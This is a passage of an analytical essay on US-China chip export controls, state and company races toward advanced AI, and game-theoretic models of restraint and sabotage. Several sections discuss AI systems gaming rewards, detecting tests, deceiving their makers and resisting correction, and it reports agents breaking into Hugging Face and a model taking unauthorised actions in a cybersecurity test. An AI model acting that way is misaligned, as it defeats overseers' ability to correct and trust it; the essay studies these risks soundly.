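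China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. A week later it extended its pause on the metals ban to 27 January 2027, although letting the pause lapse would have restored the ban. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout. On 30 November China announced that exports of some advanced legged robots would require licences, a move that The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes as tit for tat for the American robot restrictions of July. By early December China had not responded directly to the chip rule.

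This could mean that the truce is working, or that Beijing is delaying its response. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce expires less than four weeks later. Washington has added to the dispute by planning a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

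The rule quickly hurt third countries. The day after it came out, shares in two Malaysian data-centre contractors fell by nearly 20 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, much of it from investors who assumed the chips would keep coming.

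### Do the controls slow China down?

The shortage of chips hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent when the November rule came out. Beijing also bargains hard to get the controls lifted, which suggests that they don't help China.

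The forecast for 2027 gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Renting and smuggling would together supply about 40 per cent of China's advanced computing power. Suppose the rule ended both completely and nothing replaced them. This would set Chinese computing power back about nine months if it would otherwise double every year, and less than six if it would triple. Better algorithms could make the delay in finished models shorter, and real enforcement will not stop all renting and smuggling.

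The opposing argument is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent on the day the AI developers' shares fell. Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* reports that in late 2025 Chinese authorities told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Local governments also cut some data centres' power bills by up to half, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The subsidies show that switching to Chinese chips costs China money and that the state is willing to pay.

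But China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for replacing foreign chips. This is the same difficulty as with Soviet air defence. The controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers domestic customers, which funding alone had not done. Before 2022 China's technology companies preferred Nvidia and had little reason to help a local supplier improve.

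Washington has also changed the controls too often for anyone to measure their effects cleanly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. It allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200. The administration then cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If all those chips were as powerful as the H200, their combined computing power would be about 1,200 times the amount that now requires a licence when a Malaysian data centre rents it out.

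The controls probably slow Chinese AI by months while they hold, but help Chinese chipmakers over a period of years. They therefore suit a government that thinks the next two or three years of AI will be decisive better than one that expects the contest to last decades. Switching them on and off is worse than either keeping or lifting them, because China can buy chips when the controls are loose and still has a reason to develop its own.

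### Victory or managed competition

Americans disagree first about what this pressure is for. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), Matt Pottinger, who was Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argued that the United States should stop managing its contest with China and try to win it. Winning would mean that the Chinese Communist Party gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends. They wanted faster rearmament, less Chinese access to Western technology and money, and a willingness to accept more friction. Gallagher has warned that seeking dialogue instead of containment "feeds Xi Jinping's appetite for conquest". In their view, Joe Biden's search for stable relations repeated the détente of the 1970s, which they think encouraged Moscow.

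Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan took the opposite position in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019), before they joined Biden's government. They described competition with China as a condition to manage, with no expected end, and warned against assuming that China would collapse as the Soviet Union had. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, proposed a version called managed strategic competition in *Short of War* (2021). The two countries would agree on firm limits on the most dangerous matters, such as Taiwan, and compete openly in trade, technology and ideas.

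Two RAND studies give this view some historical backing. In *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries*, Mazarr, Charap and colleagues (2021) looked at rivalries over two centuries and found no statistical pattern that predicts which ones end in war. From theory and case studies, they concluded that in stable rivalries both sides accept some shared status quo and the relationship can return to normal after a shock. In their reading of the Cold War, stability most often breaks down when one side strongly believes that the other means to undermine its security and political order.

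*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) turned this into advice that directly contradicts Pottinger and Gallagher. It recommends that Washington reject absolute versions of victory in its public language and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. In technology, it recommends that the two sides agree on limits to efforts to undermine each other's progress, and that the United States say it does not want to hold back China's general economic development. Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain pair each reassurance with deterrence and don't treat the rivalry as a misunderstanding.

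Chinese officials and scholars have long disliked "competition" as a name for the relationship. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, write that Beijing never denied that the two countries compete, but objected to letting competition define everything. They welcome the 2026 formula because it moves away from asking who is winning. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who is more sceptical, told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice of strategic competition. Pu Xiaoyu, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, keeps the word but compares the contest to the Olympics in a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore think tank. The two countries, he writes, compete in many events, no single result settles the standings, and both want the games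 to continue.

### Testing the arguments on 2025

The 2025 escalation was the hardest economic pressure the United States had put on China since it ended its trade embargo in 1971, and Washington backed down first. That counts against a policy of pressing as hard as possible. Pottinger and Gallagher could fairly reply that the escalation did not follow their policy, since Trump put tariffs on allies at the same time and his government had no stockpile of magnets. A better prepared campaign might have gone differently. But if so, the United States must fix its own weak points before it presses China, which most experts estimate means waiting until about 2030.

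The aim of the pressure also mattered. Trump wanted better trade terms, so he could offer to ease the pressure in return for concessions from Xi. If he had wanted the Party to give up its ambitions, Washington would have seen cutting a tariff in exchange for soybean purchases as surrender, and Beijing would have had less reason to believe that concessions would end the pressure.

Managed competition did only a little better. The chip controls began, and China replied with the metals ban, while Campbell and Sullivan were in office and the two governments were talking regularly. Their guardrails covered ships, aircraft and crises but almost nothing about export controls. In 2025, talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng produced the truces, but only after each side had shown how much damage it could do.

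Clearer rules would still have helped in 2025 and 2026. The May truce nearly failed over how fast China had promised to issue licences, the subsidiaries rule surprised Beijing a month before a summit, and the November 2026 quarrel is about what counts as a new restriction. The two governments could agree to give 30 days' notice of new export controls and to define what their standstill covers. Advance notice would let companies stockpile before a control took effect, so the United States would probably refuse it for the most sensitive chips. The drawbacks would be much smaller for blacklists and tariffs.

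In 2025 the relationship had only one of RAND's two features. It returned to something like normal within months of an enormous shock, but the two sides shared no status quo. Mazarr et al. (2025) acknowledge this problem in science and technology, where the United States wants to lock in its lead and China regards any such arrangement as a way of holding it back. So far, fear of the next cut-off has restrained both sides in place of an accepted status quo. That may be enough for a while, but the fear weakens as new mines and chip factories make each side less dependent on the other, and the leaders have agreed on nothing to replace it beyond a deadline on 10 January.

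## States racing for advanced AI

Slowing China's AI companies by a few months is worth a trade war only if those months matter a lot. People who defend the chip controls often think the delay does matter that much, because the first country to build far more capable AI might gain a lead that no rival could close. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does almost all mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence means AI that does it far better. A state that races to build either puts pressure on its rivals, which can spend heavily to keep up, accept falling behind, or try to stop the leader.

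Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state is racing when the wish to build AGI first drives most of its actions on AI. They find four beliefs behind this policy: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would let one state dominate the rest, that it matters enormously which state that is, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. A government has much less reason to hurry if it doubts that sole control would bring dominance, or that anyone else is racing or soon will be.

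### Three dangers to the racer

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it could lose to China, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. If China is now content to follow, American talk of a race could also lead it to compete in earnest. Tirpitz made a similar mistake when his buildup of the German navy led Britain to expand its own.

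The race could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces that rush to adopt AI shorten the time leaders have to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand part of the launch decision to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were the stronger. A state could also attack before its rival pulled far ahead, because the rival could not credibly promise not to exploit its lead later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. A large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so fear about AI would make a crisis over the island more dangerous.

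Developers could lose control of AI because they train it by rewarding results, and a capable system can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Some current models can tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have reason to deceive its makers and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it takes time and staff away from safety research and makes it harder for the two leading countries to cooperate on the problem. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

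A country that cuts corners in developing superintelligence could ruin itself even if its rival did nothing. American bombers, by contrast, would have done the United States little harm if Moscow had ignored them.

The risk worth running depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. Suppose that losing control of superintelligence is a loss of 10,000 units, the same as a war in the earlier break-even calculation, and that living under a rival's superintelligence is a loss of 5,000. If racing makes the second outcome 10 percentage points less likely, that reduction is worth 500 units, and racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 5 points to the chance of losing control. If coming second would be a loss of only 500 units, the limit falls to half a point. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) feared that officials with the Cold War attitude of "better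 dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

### How much would the winner gain?

James Fearon thinks that coming second in the race for advanced AI would be far from fatal. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let one state disarm a careful nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse such a strike, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep command systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade such a power.

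Rendall and colleagues answer that people guessing at what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, there is also less reason to be confident that the winner of the race would dominate.

Karl Mueller of RAND adds, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a mistaken belief about this could itself be dangerous, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to neutralise its missiles next year may attack this year. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the same effect in an exercise on the race to AGI. The players' judgement of how much the first country to reach AGI would gain determined how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

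### The case for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepted that superintelligence might escape control, and saw this as a reason to be ahead. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of it on safety. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can stop for six months to fix a problem and still be first. He argued that Washington could then use its position to oversee an international safety regime.

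Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the policy, describe a related argument that researchers may learn to control powerful systems only by studying them and using them as assistants. Slower development would then give safety researchers more time but few additional systems to study or use.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking while the United States reaches superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or being overthrown with tolerable losses. The plan also needs a US government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The second objection is harder to answer, because a government that has told voters for years that any delay helps China will struggle to announce a six-month pause.

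Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, defends speed on different grounds in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the approach to AGI is the most dangerous time, when nobody knows how far along anyone else is, and that a short approach is safer than a long one. Once AGI arrives, rival governments could use it to simulate crises and see how the other side would interpret a blockade or a sanction. Her proposal assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use.

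Kreps's argument works only if hurrying leaves the yearly danger roughly unchanged. Ten years at an added war risk of 0.2 per cent a year come to about 2 per cent, while four years at 0.6 per cent come to about 2.4 per cent, so the shorter period would be riskier. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself makes crises more likely, since automated forces might escalate a clash before anyone could stop it. Racing governments also have more to hide, so speed and openness are hard to combine. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but this example gives her little support because they all came after the atomic bomb had arrived.

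### Is China racing?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign of a matching Chinese effort. Neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has let Nvidia sell China powerful chips. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would gain from it.

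Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. In 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, although a company's plan isn't a national one. Beijing also bargains hard for chips. China probably wants to stay close to the leader and spread AI through its economy, without committing everything to getting there first. If so, racing is riskier than Aschenbrenner allows, because it could push China into becoming the competitor he feared. But a secret state project to build superintelligence would look much the same from outside, at least early on.

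### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country then builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country builds it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

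A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The expected payoffs to one country are then:

| This country's pace | *c* = 10, rival at baseline | *c* = 10, rival accelerates | *c* = 30, rival at baseline | *c* = 30, rival accelerates |
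|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| **Accelerated** | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one as long as *c* is below 24. When *c* is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and this becomes a coordination game in which each country does best by matching the other. It is then stable for both to hold back, but also for both to accelerate.

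A country in the second situation still needs to know what its rival is doing. When *c* is 30, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is accelerating is below 20 per cent. When *c* is 100, it can hold back even if that chance is as high as 76 per cent. Greater fear of AI therefore makes up for some lack of trust, but at moderate levels of fear the two sides need good evidence about each other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so strongly.

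The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under this assumption, joining a rival that is already racing adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the things that future work could change. If a second hurried project raised the cost by more than 24, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival was racing.

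In another version of the model, the two countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns along the way. Suppose each country sticks to one pace, *c* is 10, and AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any round. Both can hold back if the baseline pace earns each of them about 0.7 units a round more than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the baseline pace has to earn 14 units more. Restraint is thus easiest while AGI seems far off, which is also when governments feel least need for an agreement. The present rush of investment also suggests that companies expect the fast pace to earn more.

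*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends RAND's work by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but in the single-round game both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest less stable. Cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when the model includes risks to both sides that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with aims its makers did not intend. Repeated play can help cooperation in the 2025 model but hurts it in Root's, so policymakers shouldn't rely on either result alone.

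Shared danger can also make an attack more tempting. To extend the 2025 example, suppose *c* is 30 and a government finds that its rival is accelerating. If it accelerates too, it can expect 30. If it could instead stop the rival's project and return both countries to the baseline, it could expect 60, minus the expected loss from war. If nuclear war is a loss of 10,000 units, attacking is better when the chance of such a war is below 0.3 per cent. If *c* is 100, the limit rises to 1 per cent. A government that is more afraid of AI has more reason to want an agreement, but it will also run more risk to stop a rival that refuses one.

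### MAIM and its four premises

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, want to turn this temptation into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would hold back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to disable the project, through anything from covert interference to physical damage. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers say so. The threat deters only if rivals can see a bid for dominance and disrupt it, the bidder believes they would, and the response stays limited.

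A rival's bid for advanced AI can be hard to detect, even though the largest projects use enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make. A country can run computing power on another's territory, outsiders can rarely tell what a data centre is computing, and better algorithms get more from the same chips. Brundage lists these limits in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold centred his 2025 criticism of MAIM on observability, arguing that a breakthrough in method may give no outward sign and that spying hard enough to find one is itself provocative. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

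Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to their critics that a government needn't measure its rival's AI directly, because AI companies are easy to spy on. They said governments should watch for AI that carries out AI research with little human help. That threshold was clearer in 2025 than it is now. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI, so companies are crossing the threshold gradually.

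False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and analysts correctly flag 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly flag 20 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about one flagged project in five would be a real bid, so a state that attacked every flagged project would mostly be sabotaging ordinary commercial projects.

Disrupting a project is easier than finding the right one, but the effect may not last. Rehman and colleagues think that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that lesser attacks would reliably stop a determined state. Supporters can answer that a threat needn't be able to stop a project, because a government may hold back if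 it expects to lose a year and a lot of money. But a six-month delay does little for a rival that is two years behind. Saboteurs would also have to act early, when they know least, because, as Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that had already reached superintelligence might be able to block an attack.

How believable the threat is depends on the kind of attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over research that looks harmless, though they note that Washington risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. In 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Threats of covert sabotage are easier to believe because states already carry it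 out. The best-known example is the computer worm, discovered by researchers in 2010, that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. But a secret attack is a poor deterrent because the victim may mistake it for a malfunction and other governments may never hear of it.

To keep the response limited, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states discuss the steps of escalation in advance and build their largest AI data centres far from cities. Rehman and colleagues still expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr thinks that MAIM also reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM rests on a standing threat to attack first. A sabotaged government would have to decide quickly whether the sabotage was a warning or the start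 of a war, and the AI incident channel that might help isn't working yet.

MAIM is more convincing as a description of the danger than as a policy. Its best defense is that frightened states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine, so they had better talk about it. Root's model supports this, since sabotage occurs in it without one. But an announced doctrine would also lead armed forces and intelligence services to prepare attacks years ahead, and a government that found those preparations during a crisis could easily mistake them for the start of a war.

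### Riding it out and holding back

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough rather than try to win the race or slow it. The idea comes from measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The country would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

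In terms of the 2025 model, rideout raises the payoff for coming second. If *B* were 60 instead of 20, a state would gain 12 instead of 24 by accelerating alone, and a *c* of only 15 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. Rideout needs no verification, because a state can protect itself whatever its rival does. It offers less protection against a system that escapes its own makers. A rival might also think a country with protected laboratories and strong defences is preparing to attack, just as China sees American missile defence as preparation for an attack.

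Mazarr also emphasizes resilience, and adds restraint. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, be somewhat open about their own, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Nobody can verify a promise not to attack, so the proposal depends mostly on intelligence and resilience.

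Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate. He argues that discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so even a brilliant AI would take years to turn its advantage into power. That is plausible for weapons and industry, but less so for hacking, where a better program can be used the same day. Continued American investment may also look like racing to Beijing.

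A moratorium asks the most of both sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest alone. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, and losing control of superintelligence costs both sides *C*, which can be more than 1. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A country that pauses runs no such risk from its own AI but gives up speed. Their formulas give the smallest *C* at which each country pauses, here for a contest in which the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot:

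| This country pauses | Evenly matched rivals | Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Follower with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the other pauses** | 1.6 | Always | 3.7 |
| **Even if the other races** | 8.9 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Evenly matched rivals race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the winner's prize, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Reducing what the winner gains, as rideout aims to do, therefore makes a pause easier to reach.

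Aschenbrenner's claim about leads is partly right. A clear lead makes the leader much more willing to pause but the follower less willing. When *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses while the follower races, and the leader's chance of winning drops from 90 per cent to about 67 per cent.

The pause in this model is gentler than a real moratorium would be, because one country still reaches superintelligence and collects the prize, only more slowly and with no risk of losing control. Nobody knows how to guarantee that control. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this evidence predates Donald Trump's return to office, and Rendall and colleagues record that he was still declaring in September 2026 that whoever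 wins AI wins.

Verifying a moratorium would require knowing where the advanced chips are, who controls them and what they are computing. Brundage proposes inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with special hardware that could confirm certain facts about an AI system without revealing the rest. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contribute to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic because civilian and military AI often look identical, so thorough inspection would expose a country's commercial and military secrets together. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. Such standards would be easier to check but would not stop the race.

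Chip-based verification may also work only for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even so, a moratorium that held for several years would give safety researchers more time.

States can share safety technology with rivals without inspections. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it gained nothing if its rival couldn't control its weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that states should publish methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. The parallel is imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

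## Competing AI companies

A handful of companies build nearly all of the most capable AI, so the race between states is partly a race between firms. A company also puts pressure on its rivals when it releases a stronger model, cuts its prices or hires away their researchers. Rivals then have to spend more to keep up, and they can respond by working faster and spending less time on safety.

Competition between AI companies should be safer in some ways than competition between states. Companies can't lawfully attack each other. Courts can enforce contracts between them, which eases the commitment problem Fearon described, and a government can impose the same rule on all of them at once. Losing is also less frightening, since the staff of a failed company can find work with the winner.

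A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping some tests, and that this adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $5 trillion. The expected cost to everyone is $50 billion, but the owners' share is at most $10 billion, so they can expect to profit from skipping the tests. An accident at one company can also hurt other AI companies through stricter laws, lost public trust or direct damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

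### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety teams competing to build AI would give up. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

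A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus *e* to the losers, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

With two teams, *e* at 1 and µ at 2, suppose first that neither knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety from 100 per cent to 99 raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now adds a point of disaster risk. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

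If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 would probably lose if it were careful, so it lowers its safety to 0.2, while a team with a capability of 1.8 keeps its safety at 0.9. The more capable team still wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

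If both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts safety until the follower has no reason to compete. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3. The follower could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain, and the follower doesn't prefer disaster to losing. The race is therefore most dangerous when the two are close. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

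The formulas give these risks for other cases, all with µ at 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity add to the danger here, as expected, but surprisingly, so does information. A team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. A team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest, though at low enmity and low µ it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself.

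This can be reconciled with RAND's model of states, in which rivals need good evidence about each other before they can hold back, because the two models concern different information. Countries in RAND's model need to know whether a rival is cutting corners, while the harm in the Oxford model comes from teams learning how capable everyone is. An inspector who confirmed that a company had kept its safeguards, without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough, would help in both models.

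In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed the details of what drove the speed-up, partly to avoid giving competitors a "roadmap", but competitors can still see from the published figure how fast they must move to keep up.

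The model has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but some customers and researchers prefer a careful company.

### The Intelligence Rising games

People don't calculate like the teams in a model, so games are one way to see what they might do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI. Usually two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, before it knows what the others are doing, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among lines of AI development. A facilitator then decides what happens and tracks each team's budget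 and its soft, hard and cyber power.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their decisions. They also sided with their home governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it by nationalising companies or partnering with them, and even then players often deceived one another.

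"Often" is imprecise here because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings therefore rest heavily on the three facilitators' memories. Those three also helped design the game, judged the results of the players' moves (including how safe an advanced AI turned out to be) and wrote the study. At least some players in 39 games worked in AI development or governance or were training to, which made the moves more realistic. But many players came from groups already worried about AI, and their air strikes had no real consequences. The games are good evidence that sensible people can talk themselves into such a war, but they are almost no help in estimating how likely one is.

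### Clauses about competitors

Some AI companies have published the conditions under which they might relax their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

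Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause from October 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still expected to delay if it was clearly ahead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument behind these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little once a rival offers the same dangerous capability without them. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's system could cause an accident independently. Suppose a careless company has a 2 per cent chance of losing control and a careful one 0.5 per cent. Two careless companies run a combined risk of about 4 per cent.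 If only one of them becomes careful, the risk falls to about 2.5 per cent.

The clauses also make each company's standards depend on its rivals'. If every company has such a clause, a lapse by one allows all the others to relax their standards. OpenAI's clause limits the decline by requiring the company to stay more protective than the competitor, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has done so.

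### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to be more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

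Between the incidents and the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, but each company had also just had an accident, which explains the pauses at least as well.

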